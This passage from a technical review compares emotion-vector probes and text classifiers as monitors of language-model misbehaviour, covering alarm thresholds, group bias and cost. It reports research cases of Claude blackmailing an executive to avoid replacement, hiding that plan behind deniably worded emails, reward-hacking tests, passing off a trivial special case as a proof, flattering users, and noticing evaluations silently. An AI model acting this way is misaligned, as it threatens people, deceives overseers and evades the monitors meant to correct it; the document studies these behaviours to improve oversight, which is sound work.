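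This result supports probes less than it first appears to. The researchers judged the transcripts by reading them, and they give examples rather than a count of the steered runs that looked calm. The trick was also visible in the text, since Claude wrote that most of the test lists followed a pattern and that it could use a formula, and its code checked only ten entries. A language model instructed to look for reward hacking could have caught this without detecting any emotion.

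### Blackmail and sycophancy

In the blackmail scenario, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails reveal that the company will replace Alex at 5 p.m., that only the chief technology officer can stop this, and that he is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the released version recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone in it. Without steering, the earlier version blackmailed him in 22% of runs. (The paper gives this figure for one scenario, while Sofroniew and colleagues' shorter summary gives it for a set of similar ones.)

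Here the desperation did show in the text. In one run steered towards "desperate", Claude wrote in its private reasoning that the threat was its only chance to survive. In another transcript, Claude laid out its plan to blackmail in its private reasoning but wrote the email in careful, deniable language. A classifier that saw only the email might have missed the blackmail that one with access to the reasoning would have caught.

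Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" lowered the blackmail rate, so the behaviour did not simply increase with negative sentiment. Steering away from nervousness, another negative emotion, led to more blackmail, and the model reasoned confidently with few moral reservations. Steering towards anger increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, beyond which the rate fell. At high strength, the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten to reveal. A monitor that measured only whether the activations were positive or negative would therefore be poor at detecting blackmail.

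Polarity can even be misleading for other kinds of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one test, a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, Claude politely explained why coincidences can look like predictions. With "loving" at +0.1, it called the ability a profound gift. With "calm" at −0.1, it swore at the user and told them to see a psychiatrist immediately.

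More "calm" reduced blackmail and reward hacking but increased sycophancy. An operator using emotion vectors as warnings therefore needs to choose them for each kind of misbehaviour, and for sycophancy the warning sign is a pleasant emotion.

### Runs without steering

Steering shows that a vector can influence behaviour, but a monitor has to predict behaviour in ordinary runs. Sofroniew and colleagues provide some evidence on this from six versions of the blackmail prompt, each run 50 times without steering. On the versions that led to more blackmail, "desperate" activation tended to be higher and "calm" activation lower, even at the colon just before Claude's reply.

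However, all 50 runs of a prompt have identical activations up to that colon, so the comparison rests on six values, not 300. The score at the colon also can't be used to predict which of the 50 runs will end in blackmail. The researchers found a similar pattern in activations during the replies, but by then the text may already contain the plan.

In an unsteered run of the list task, "desperate" activation rose as the tests kept failing, rose most when Claude considered the trick, and fell when the trick passed the tests. Activation was high in passages such as a complaint that the time limit was unreasonably strict. A reader would have noticed the pressure at about the same time as the probe detected it.

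### The limit on what activations can add

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, explains why this should not be surprising. A model computes its activations from the text in its context, so they can't contain any information about the outcome that the full context lacks. In symbols,

I(Y; A | O) = 0

Y is the outcome to predict, such as whether the model will blackmail someone. A is the activation. O is everything observable at that moment, which here includes the system prompt, the user's messages, any tool results and the model's reasoning so far. I is mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one variable from another, and the vertical bar means "given". The formula means that someone who already knows O learns nothing more about Y from A.

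A fixed model always computes the same activation A from the same context O, so A = f(O). Any rule h that makes a prediction from A can therefore be written as a rule that makes the same prediction from O, h(f(O)). The model's random choice of words doesn't change this, because the model computes the activation before it chooses the next word.

Suppose half of a coding agent's tasks are ordinary and half are impossible. It cheats on 10% of the ordinary tasks and 70% of the impossible ones, and a probe gives a high score only on the impossible ones. Someone who reads the whole task can tell which kind it is, so they estimate the risk of cheating at 10% or 70% with or without the probe. But someone who sees only the first line of the reply, which is the same for both kinds, can only estimate the risk at 40%. For this person, the probe reduces the uncertainty about cheating from 0.97 bits to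 0.68, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

The formula applies to the best possible text classifier, which may be impossible to find. A probe can still beat a real text classifier in two ways.

One way a probe can have an advantage over a text classifier is by using computation the monitored model has already done. The Tylenol prompts include the dose of 8,000 mg but not the fact that it can kill. The monitored model has learned this fact from its training data and applies it before the probe takes its measurement. A small text classifier would have to learn it from its own training data. A large language model used as the classifier probably knows it already, so the probe's advantage depends heavily on which text classifier it is compared with.

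An internal probe may also need fewer labels than a text classifier. If the model already represents desperation along one direction, a few dozen examples may be enough to find it, while a text classifier might need thousands to learn every way of describing a desperate situation. Gao points out that such a claim needs its own evidence, such as accuracy at several training-set sizes or a comparison with equal resources.

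### Where the limit does not apply

In a steered run, researchers add the "desperate" vector to the model's activations, so a reader can't find the cause of the desperation in the text. In an ordinary run, the activations depend only on the context, so something in it must have raised the "desperate" activation, and a sufficiently good reader could in principle find it. Claude's calm transcripts under "desperate" steering therefore don't show that ordinary transcripts with high "desperate" activation would look calm too.

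The limit also applies only to a monitor that sees everything the model saw. A classifier that receives a reply without the system prompt, the earlier messages or the private reasoning lacks information that the activations contain. Many companies run moderation this way, so a probe could reveal something new. But giving the classifier the missing text might work just as well, and operators should make that comparison first.

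A third exception arises when the models themselves differ. The function f depends on the model's weights, so two fine-tuned versions can have different activations on the same prompt. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Falcon models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, once on ordinary instructions and once on examples of reward hacking. They trained linear classifiers on features of the activations to tell the two versions apart, then applied these classifiers to versions trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% reward-hacking examples.

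The monitor's F1 on these mixtures ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers. The signal was strongest early in the reasoning in Llama but grew towards the end in Qwen.

Because GPT-4o made its judgments from the text, these results can't show that activations reveal reward hacking that isn't visible in the text. They do suggest that a probe could give an earlier warning, but Wilhelm and colleagues compared their monitor with verdicts on finished answers. Showing that a probe warns earlier would also require running a text classifier on the same unfinished answers. Their probes also detect reward hacking directly, not an emotion associated with it.

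### Activations and visible text compared

On four prediction tasks, Gao compared monitors that use activations with monitors that use the text available at the same moment. The table gives each monitor's AUROC.

| What the monitor predicts | Visible text | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a message is high-stakes | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Whether Llama will refuse a request | 0.899 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
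| Whether an agent will obey instructions planted in a tool's output | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.799 |
| Whether a browser agent will fail | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.871 |

For high-stakes messages, the text monitor was a weak baseline because it used only word features. For the other tasks, it also had predictions from a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, yet activations still clearly helped to predict refusals. This makes sense because whether Llama refuses depends on its own tendencies, which another model has to infer from the request. The result also agrees with Mishra and colleagues' finding that activations just before a reply are closely tied to the individual model's decision.

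For the two kinds of agent, the advantage of adding activations to the text was too small to distinguish from zero. In a check before the final test on planted instructions, the combined monitor did slightly worse than the text monitor. None of the four tasks involves emotion, but they show that access to activations does not guarantee a better prediction, even of the model's own behaviour.

### False alarms from other people's emotions

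Emotion vectors respond to the emotions of anyone in the text. In the blackmail transcript, "desperate" activation first jumped when Claude read an email in which the technology officer begged a colleague to keep his affair secret. A monitor tracking that activation would have raised an alarm when Claude had only read its emails.

Restricting the monitor to Claude's own words would remove that false alarm but not others. When a user wrote that they planned to kill themselves that night, Sofroniew and colleagues found extremely high "desperate" activation both in the message and in Claude's reply, which urged the user to call a crisis line, as a developer would want. A bank's customers also write about evictions and lost savings, so its chatbot might set off a desperation alarm most often when it responds with the most care.

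Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a similar result. Anthropic asked the model to choose between pairs of tasks and correlated its preferences with its emotion vectors. When the model was asked which task would be most helpful, the "desperate" vector had the strongest positive correlation with its choices (0.48). One of the tasks was helping a small business owner who had missed a loan deadline because of a hospital stay. The vector was probably responding to the user's predicament rather than to any pressure on the model.

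Fiction causes the same problem. When a user asked for a monologue by an AI character that develops its own goals, the "guilt" vector was active throughout Claude's text. Sofroniew and colleagues also searched transcripts from Claude's training for the highest emotion activations. Most came from emotional writing that the task called for, such as role-play, or from emotional material Claude was reading. Less often, they looked like Claude's own reaction to a situation, such as "panicked" when a user account it needed did not exist.

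### Scores that change from token to token

A monitor that uses emotion vectors can also miss a problem because their activation changes quickly. In the coding run, "desperate" activation fell after the trick had worked, and in the blackmail run it fell when Claude moved on to an ordinary email. A single measurement at the end of the task would have looked normal. The monitor therefore has to score every token and record the peaks, which creates more chances for false alarms.

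A low emotion score in the middle of a conversation doesn't mean that the cause of an earlier high score has gone away, because the model can retrieve the earlier information through attention when it becomes relevant. Sofroniew and colleagues compared two prompts in which a user announces an anniversary party. In one, the user first says that the marriage has been really good lately, and in the other, that it has been really hard. In early layers, the activations on the identical words about the party were almost the same. In late layers, the "happy" activation stayed lower after the bad news, and the difference was still pronounced at the colon before the reply.

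Training can also change the normal level of a score. Sonnet 4.5's training as an assistant raised its activation on vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" and lowered it on "playful" and "enthusiastic". The shifts were similar for neutral and difficult prompts, with a correlation of 0.90. A high "gloomy" score may therefore be ordinary for one version of a model and unusual for another, so operators should compare each score with the same version's scores on routine conversations.

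### Emotions that the text implies but does not express

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for vectors that represent hidden emotion. They generated dialogues in which a character feels one emotion and displays another, such as an employee who is desperate after missing a promotion but discusses it calmly with a colleague. They used 15 emotions, which gave 210 pairs of felt and displayed emotions, and generated 100 dialogues for each pair. They then averaged the activations over the character's words to get a vector for each concealed emotion.

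The resulting vectors were most active where the context implied an emotion that the speaker denied or avoided, as in "I am not angry". They did not represent concealed states in general, so the researchers call them emotion deflection vectors. When they steered the model with the sadness deflection vector, a character who had just lost his grandmother said he was fine and needed to be alone.

Activations and text disagreed most literally when Claude wrote its politely worded blackmail email. The ordinary "angry" vector had low activation, but the anger deflection vector was active. Steering with deflection vectors had little or no effect on the blackmail rate, whereas steering with the ordinary "angry" vector had a large effect. The anger deflection vector therefore seems to track the email's composed manner in a situation where anger would be natural, rather than hidden anger or a cause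 of the blackmail.

The anger deflection vector would also make a bad alarm. It was active when users insulted Claude and Claude answered calmly, which is how a bank wants its chatbot to respond. It was also active on some strongly positive prompts, for reasons the researchers could not explain. A text classifier that gets the whole conversation could detect the same contrast, because both the insult and the calm answer are in the text.

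### How Anthropic uses emotion probes

Sofroniew and colleagues propose using emotion vectors to monitor models while they run. Strong activation of "desperate" or "angry" could trigger closer checks of the output, human review or steering to calm the model. They argue in their summary that this might work better than a watchlist of specific bad behaviours, since a desperate reaction can occur in many situations. That generality would help catch misbehaviour nobody has thought to list, but it also makes the vectors respond to crisis calls, begging emails and fiction. The experiments don't measure how often an alarm based on the vectors would be right, so they support testing the proposal but not yet using it.

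For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic applied the vectors to recorded transcripts. In one, a tool returned no output and the model tried 847 times to get around the problem. "Frustrated" peaked early, "desperate" built up gradually, and "sorry" rose as the model drafted its apology. In another, the model had to prove an inequality that can't be proved. "Desperate" rose through its failed attempts and dropped when the model settled on proving a trivial special case, which it presented as a solution.

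In some transcripts, the vectors rose before reward hacking, as they had in Sonnet 4.5. But Anthropic reports that negative emotion frequently appeared in the text as well as the activations. The model wrote "ugh" and "I'm stuck" while working on the proof, and it called one of its workarounds for the broken tool a desperate hack. So in these unsteered runs, a text classifier with access to the reasoning would often have had something to detect.

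The card also describes "answer thrashing", in which the model repeatedly tries to write one word and produces another. Across 40 examples, the "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" vectors spiked at the first wrong answer, stayed high while the model struggled and returned to normal when it recovered. Anthropic estimates that this happens in about 0.01% of training transcripts. Automatic scores can help people find these rare cases among millions of transcripts, and a false alarm in that search wastes only a reader's time. Anthropic has sometimes used signs of negative emotion, a broader category than emotion vectors, to find and fix badly framed training tasks.

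A better example of activations revealing something unstated doesn't involve emotion. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often recognises that it is being evaluated but doesn't always say so. The card's analyses of the model's internals also indicate that it represents some reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out. The clues that a scenario is a test are still in the context, as Gao's formula requires, but a reader of the transcript would have to guess whether the model had noticed them.

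Training could also weaken the connection between emotion vectors and behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express negative emotions may teach it to conceal them instead, which would make text less informative and probes more useful. But training might change the activations too. *fable and mythos model welfare*, a commentary on the June card, reports that Mythos 5's emotion probes showed more joy and tranquillity and less sadness and fear when the prompt introduced the questioner as a member of Anthropic's model welfare team. The commentary suggests that the model may have learned to show positive emotions when it knows it is being tested, well enough to affect the probes. A simpler possibility is that a friendly introduction makes positive emotions more relevant to the conversation, as it would for any character the model writes. Comparing this introduction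 with an equally friendly one that doesn't mention a test would help distinguish the two explanations.

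## Setting an alarm threshold

A probe or text classifier scores each conversation, but the bank must decide how high a score has to be before someone reads the conversation. AUROC is a poor guide because it averages over every possible threshold, and the bank will use only one. The bank has thousands of ordinary conversations a day, so the threshold must be high enough that very few of them cross it.

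Suppose monitor A ranks every angry conversation above 92% of the ordinary ones and below the other 8%. Its AUROC is 0.92. But if the bank accepts a false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold is higher than the score of every angry conversation, and the monitor catches none of them. Monitor B ranks half of the angry conversations above everything else and the other half at random. Its AUROC is 0.75, but at the same false-positive rate it catches just over half of the angry conversations.

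Gao found a milder version of this reversal in a probe that predicts refusals. Training it to rank well at low false-positive rates reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold meant to allow 10% false positives, its recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its actual false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. With a 5% target, the same approach lowered recall, so it isn't reliable. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), on malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, also found that the models with the best overall ranking were not always the best at low false-positive rates.

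A more reliable way to choose a threshold has four steps:

1. Decide what counts as one false alarm.
2. Set a budget, which is the highest acceptable false-positive rate.
3. Choose the threshold using negative cases that played no part in training the monitor.
4. Test the monitor once on new cases, without adjusting the threshold afterwards.

### What counts as one false alarm

A false alarm costs the bank something when an employee opens a conversation and finds nothing wrong. If the monitor scores every message and any message can set off the alarm, the bank should count false alarms per conversation. With a false-positive rate of p per reading and n independent readings, the chance of at least one false alarm is

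1 − (1 − p)^n

For ten readings at 5%, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40.1%.

| Readings per conversation | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

Readings from one conversation are rarely independent. A customer who always writes bluntly may set off the alarm with every message. With a false alarm rate of 5% per message and ten messages per conversation, the rate per conversation can be anywhere from 5%, if all false alarms cluster like this, to 50%, if no conversation has more than one. The bank can't calculate the rate per conversation from the rate per message, so it has to measure it.

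Kramár and colleagues found that a maximum-based Gemini probe flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts but 82% of harmless long prompts at the same threshold. For a similar probe, the rate rose from 1.9% on the short prompts to 44% on the long ones.

If a monitor can raise an alarm at any step of a conversation, its threshold should be calibrated on the highest score in each conversation. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) does this, counting a harmless conversation as one false alarm if the score at any step crosses the threshold. When the paper applied the method to Llama Guard's scores on conversations with people trying to provoke harmful replies, false alarms stayed within the chosen limit, but recall stayed below 80%. Calibration controls the false alarm rate, but it doesn't make the scores better at distinguishing harmful conversations from harmless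 ones.

### Setting the budget

The budget should depend on how many alarms people can handle. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) does this calculation for industrial plants. A detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so a false-positive rate of 1% means about 29 false alarms a day, and 0.1% means about three. If the bank has 20,000 ordinary conversations a day and its staff can check 100 false alarms a day, its budget is a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

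Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error. They counted a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question a twenty-fifth as much as one on ordinary traffic. A bank could similarly decide that a false alarm on a tense but civil conversation matters less than one on a cheerful conversation. Unlike a budget, though, weights don't limit the number of false alarms.

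### Why a 5% budget needs 59 negative cases

If the threshold is set so that 5% of a sample of ordinary conversations score above it, the true false-positive rate will often be higher than 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated this method on 1,000 datasets in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, and only about half of the thresholds had a true false-positive rate within 5%. A sample's highest scores are sometimes lower than usual by chance, which makes the threshold too low.

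To be 95% confident of staying within the budget, the bank needs a more cautious threshold. The most cautious one a sample can provide is its highest score. Consider the score that exactly 5% of all ordinary conversations exceed. If at least one conversation in the sample scores above it, so does the threshold, and the bank stays within its budget. The threshold is too low only if all n conversations in the sample fall below that score. Each one does so with probability 0.95, so the bank needs

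0.95^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

With 58 conversations the risk of failure is 5.1%, and with 59 it is 4.8%. Smaller budgets need far more cases.

| Budget | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum negative cases | 29 | 59 | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |

A sample larger than the minimum is better, because the highest of 59 scores is usually a stricter threshold than necessary. The true false-positive rate at that threshold averages 1/60, or 1.7%, so the monitor misses cases it could catch at the permitted 5%. With 93 conversations, the bank can use the second-highest score instead, and Gao's sample of 372 allowed 11 scores above the threshold.

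Schirmer and colleagues also describe a weaker guarantee, under which the false-positive rate stays within the budget on average over many possible calibration samples. If k of the n calibration cases exceed the threshold, the condition is

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ budget

With 100 cases and a 5% budget, the average guarantee allows four cases above the threshold, while a guarantee with 95% confidence allows only one. The average guarantee therefore gives higher recall, but an unlucky bank could exceed its budget for as long as it keeps the threshold.

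Negative cases are usually easy to find, and Tyagi and Heimersheim designed their training experiments around having plenty of them. But the 59 must be independent, so ten conversations with the same customer don't count as ten. Someone also has to check the labels, because a single furious conversation labelled as ordinary could have the highest score and push the threshold far too high. When cases are scarce, *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) avoids the minimum by assuming a particular statistical model for the data. Its example is a medical dataset with only 31 cases of the relevant class. A bank with thousands of ordinary conversations doesn't need this assumption.

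### Results at fixed budgets

Gao followed this procedure for the four prediction tasks in the previous section, with 95% confidence and budgets of 5% and 10%. The table gives recall on the test cases, with the actual false-positive rate in brackets.

| Task | Calibration negatives | Monitor | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | Text | 37.8% (0.33%) | 66.6% (4.97%) |
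| | | Probe | 50.0% (0.99%) | 64.6% (1.99%) |
| | | Both | 64.2% (0.66%) | 74.2% (2.32%) |
| Refusals | 372 | Text | 61.3% (4.67%) | 74.1% (11.76%) |
| | | Probe | 71.9% (1.83%) | 77.8% (8.72%) |
| | | Both | 71.9% (2.43%) | 78.2% (9.13%) |
| Planted instructions (AgentDojo) | 100 | Text | 5.3% (2.67%) | 57.9% (20.00%) |
| | | Probe | 5.3% (0%) | 52.6% (18.67%) |
| | | Both | 2.6% (0%) | 57.9% (20.00%) |
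| Browser agent failures | 23 | All | No threshold | No threshold |

The combined monitor for high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957 but missed over a third of these requests at the 5% budget. No monitor met the standard Gao had set in advance, which was 80% recall at both budgets. Activations still helped on the first two tasks. For high-stakes requests at the 5% budget, adding them to the text monitor raised recall by 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 43). The probe alone beat the text monitor by 12 points, but this lead could be due to chance (interval −4 to 36).

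The largest gap between ranking and detection was on AgentDojo, the benchmark for planted instructions. Another probe, which used the average activation, had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% budget and only four at the 10% budget. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the AUROC is for single attempts, while each of the 38 cases pools up to ten attempts at the same task. Pooling also made a large difference to the text monitor, whose recall at the 5% budget was 36% with one attempt per case and 5% with up to ten, although the one-attempt version had only 14 positive cases.

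At the 10% budget, all three AgentDojo monitors in the table had false-positive rates of 19% to 20%. The probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 negative cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been under 0.2%. They came from different user tasks, and a threshold certified on one kind of case isn't guaranteed to hold on another.

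The browser agent had only 23 independent calibration cases, too few for Gao's procedure to set a threshold at either budget. Without a threshold, the monitor never raises an alarm, so its false-positive rate is zero.

### Alarms in a million conversations

To illustrate what these rates would mean for a review team, suppose a company has one million conversations, of which 1,000 are true cases. This example assumes that Gao's rates for high-stakes requests at the 5% budget would be the same for sentiment.

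| Monitor | True cases caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 378 | 3,300 | 10.3% |
| Probe | 500 | 9,900 | 4.8% |
| Both | 642 | 6,600 | 8.9% |

Even with the text monitor, which has the highest precision, reviewers would read about nine harmless conversations for each real case. A company could send the flagged conversations to a second monitor before reviewers read them, an option the next section covers.

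The table doesn't show that the text monitor is better than the probe. All three monitors had the same 5% limit on false positives, but with only 69 calibration cases, each threshold had to be the highest of 69 scores, which depends heavily on chance. The text monitor's false-positive rate was a third of the probe's. If the company lowered the text monitor's threshold until it also raised 9,900 false alarms, it would catch more than 378 cases, but Gao's results don't show how many more. The combined monitor's lead over the probe is clearer, because it caught more cases with fewer false alarms.

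The false-positive rates are also very uncertain because they match only one, three and two false alarms among 302 negative cases. One false alarm in 302 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.01% to 1.8%, so the 3,300 false alarms in the table could be anywhere from fewer than 100 to about 18,000. To compare monitors at rates this low, a company would need thousands of negative test cases. It should also compare the monitors' recall at the same number of false alarms.

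As with ToxicChat, precision also depends on how common true cases are. If they made up 2% of conversations instead of 0.1%, the probe's precision would be about 51% at the same threshold. Anger at a bank may well occur in more than one conversation in a thousand, so the bank should estimate how common it is before deciding that a monitor is unusable.

### Topics, languages and ways of speaking

A threshold can meet its budget overall and still exceed it for some customers. Suppose 90% of the bank's ordinary conversations are about everyday matters and have a false-positive rate of 0.5%, while the other 10% are with fraud victims and have a rate of 8%. The overall rate is 1.25%, but nearly two thirds of the false alarms come from fraud victims. Gao's AgentDojo test had a similar imbalance. At the 5% budget, the text monitor's only two false alarms both came from tasks in the chat program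 Slack, where its rate was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall.

Evidence suggests that the way people speak can affect an emotion classifier's output as much as the topic does. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested several classifiers on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of them with many features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Only African American speakers of the dialect labelled those tweets. Among tweets without anger, SpanEmo, a popular classifier based on BERT, wrongly detected anger in 60% of those in AAVE and 25% of the others. GPT-4o-mini's false-positive rate was lower, but still 2.8 times as high for AAVE as for the other tweets. Profanity seems to be part of the reason, since it influenced the classifiers more than the dialect's speakers.

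The researchers counted an emotion as present if SpanEmo's score was at least 0.05, a very low threshold. A higher one would reduce both rates but might not bring them closer together. The choice of annotators also matters, because the classifiers agreed more on anger with annotators who didn't speak AAVE than with those who did. A bank whose annotators were all people who don't speak it could miss much of the problem.

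Groups can also differ in recall. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) tested word lists, trained classifiers and language models on 1.7 million posts that their writers had tagged with their own mood. All three kinds of method made more errors on men's posts than on women's. The gap was among the smallest for posts tagged "angry" and among the largest for "furious". In a smaller dataset, human annotators also misjudged men's emotions more often, with error rates of 27.8% for men and 23.6% for women. A monitor with equal false-positive rates for men and women could therefore still catch their anger at different rates. Annotators may also label some furious messages from men as ordinary, which would raise the threshold for everyone.

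False-alarm rates can differ between groups because of differences in the text as well as in how a classifier treats the groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) examined hate-speech classifiers, one of which flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. When the comparison used the same sentences for every group, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Most of the classifier's false positives on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, and the test had no equivalent sentences for some groups. Matched sentences help the bank find the cause of a difference, but it needs real customer messages to find out whose messages are wrongly flagged.

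The closest evidence on using one threshold across languages comes from Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*. They tested 25 language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each possible answer, on tasks that included toxicity and topic classification. They left sentiment texts written natively in each language out of the comparison because their difficulty varies. For each model, they chose a threshold above which 95% of its English answers were correct. Above the same threshold, accuracy averaged 92.6% in the 13 other languages and 90.0% in Tamil, because the models' confidence fell only about half as much as their accuracy.

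Setting a new threshold for each language fixed most of this. Average accuracy rose to 93.7% with 50 labelled items per language and to 94.9% with 500. But the models then had to leave more questions unanswered. They answered 85% of the English questions and only 60% of the Tamil ones. The calibration texts should come from people, because models did better on a language model's translations than on human translations of the same texts. A bank that calibrated on machine translations of its English complaints would probably underestimate its errors.

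Most of these studies tested only text classifiers, so they can't show whether probes have smaller gaps. A probe could have some advantage across languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that for nearly all languages other than English, a model's confidence matched its accuracy better in layers shortly before the last one than in the last layer. But that result is for question answering. Like a text classifier, a sentiment probe learns from human labels, so it could pick up the same errors about dialect and gender.

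The bank can set separate thresholds for groups it can identify, such as languages and topics, but each group needs its own calibration cases. At a 1% budget, ten groups need at least 2,990 cases in total. If each threshold has a 95% chance of meeting its budget and the samples are independent, the chance that all ten do is still only about 60%. To be 95% confident that all ten thresholds meet a 5% budget, the bank could allow each a 0.5% chance of exceeding it, which raises the minimum from 59 cases per group to 104.

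Dialect and gender are harder, because the bank usually doesn't know them and would have to guess. It could instead recruit people from different groups to supply and label test messages, calibrate a threshold for each group, and use the highest one for everyone. That would protect the group with the most false alarms, but the monitor would miss more real anger among everyone else.

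## Cost, maintenance and combined monitors

After setting a threshold, the bank has to run the monitor on every conversation and keep it accurate as the chatbot changes. Probes are far cheaper to run than most text classifiers but harder to maintain. A company can also combine the two by running an expensive text monitor only on the conversations a probe can't classify confidently.

### Counting operations

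A linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B multiplies each of the 8,192 numbers in an activation by a weight and adds the results, which takes roughly 16,000 operations per token. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a text classifier with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion. The classifier therefore needs about a million times as many operations as the probe, in line with the saving of six orders of magnitude that McKenzie and colleagues report.

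An attention probe needs about twice as many operations as a linear probe because it has two directions. It doesn't have to return to earlier tokens, because it can keep two running totals, as Kramár and colleagues point out:

N = sum of exp(q · a) × (v · a)

D = sum of exp(q · a)

The score is N/D, and each new token adds one term to each total.

Smaller text classifiers narrow the gap in compute. A DeBERTa encoder with 418 million parameters needs about 0.8 billion operations per token, 50,000 times as many as the linear probe. A TF-IDF classifier needs fewer operations than the probe.

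How much this matters depends on traffic. Suppose the bank's 20,000 ordinary conversations a day have 1,000 tokens each. The 8-billion-parameter classifier then needs 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a day, which would take 53 minutes on a processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second. The probe would take about three thousandths of a second. Employees who check 100 false alarms a day at three minutes each would spend five hours on them. For a company of this size, computation is a small expense with either monitor, and a text classifier that saved the reviewers an hour a day might pay for itself. A company with a billion such conversations a day would need about 1,850 of these processors running around the clock for the classifier, so it has a strong reason to prefer a probe.

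### Storage, engineering and labels

The count also leaves out the compute and storage needed to collect activations. Little of either is needed while the chatbot is running, but training a probe requires activations from the labelled texts. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations take up 16 kilobytes per token. For 2,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens, that is about 33 gigabytes for one layer and 2.6 terabytes for all 80. A builder who has already chosen a mean probe can store just one average per conversation, or 33 megabytes for one layer. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing single-layer activations on disk because this makes it much faster to try new probe designs.

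The developer also has to change the software that runs the chatbot so that it passes activations to the probe. Kramár and colleagues thank more than a dozen people for their work adding probes to Gemini's production systems. A text classifier can instead run as a separate service that receives a copy of the conversation.

Labelling takes about as long for a probe as for a fine-tuned classifier. At 30 seconds per message, 2,000 labels take about 17 hours, and ambiguous messages need a second opinion. A prompted model needs no training labels, but the bank still needs labelled conversations to test it and set its threshold.

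### Measured costs and delays

Kramár and colleagues estimate that their Gemini probes need less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a prompted language model. One likely reason the fraction isn't closer to a millionth is that their probes first pass each activation through a small neural network with layers 100 units wide, which takes about 100 times as much computation as projecting it onto a single direction.

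Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of reusing a model's computation in monitors (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, 2025). They trained the monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts to detect requests for information about biological weapons. The table gives each monitor's extra computation as a share of the main model's. Values with asterisks are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the architecture confidential.

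| Monitor | Extra computation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1%* | Worse than the smallest separate classifier (0.6%) |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1%* | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | About the same as the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25%* | Slightly better than a separate classifier costing 25% |

The moving-average probe gives each token a running score, half from the new token and half from the previous running score, and takes the highest value. This helps with long prompts and adds almost no computation. The retrained layer is a copy of the model's last layer, fine-tuned to detect harmful prompts. It reuses the chatbot's computation from all earlier layers and leaves the chatbot's own layers unchanged. Retraining up to 16 layers instead of one did not clearly improve results.

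This is good evidence that monitors using a large model's activations can do much of what a separate classifier does. But the attacks in the test data came from people trying to get past other classifiers, so these monitors might do worse against people who target them.

For live monitoring, delay can matter more than total computation. Gao measured the delay from copying one layer's activations out of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With one request at a time, the delay was too small to detect against a forward pass of about 26 milliseconds, and with eight at a time it added 0.067%. The copied activations took up 4 to 41 mebibytes, depending on text length. These figures leave out the probe's own computation, which is also fast. In *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on unfaithful behaviour in AI agents, scoring took 0.12 to 0.18 milliseconds once the activations were available.

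Calls to a language model that judged the same agents took about one to three seconds and became more expensive with more context. When GPT-4o-mini received an agent's full record instead of only its final answer, the average length rose from 1,160 to 4,960 tokens. A bank will also pay more if it gives its text monitor the whole conversation, as a fair comparison requires.

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) reports similar delays for prompted models that look for attacks.

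| Model | Seconds per prompt | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1.5 | 0.844 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 2.0 | 0.854 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.7 | 0.863 |
| GPT-5.1 | about 4 | 0.871 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.9 | 0.863 |

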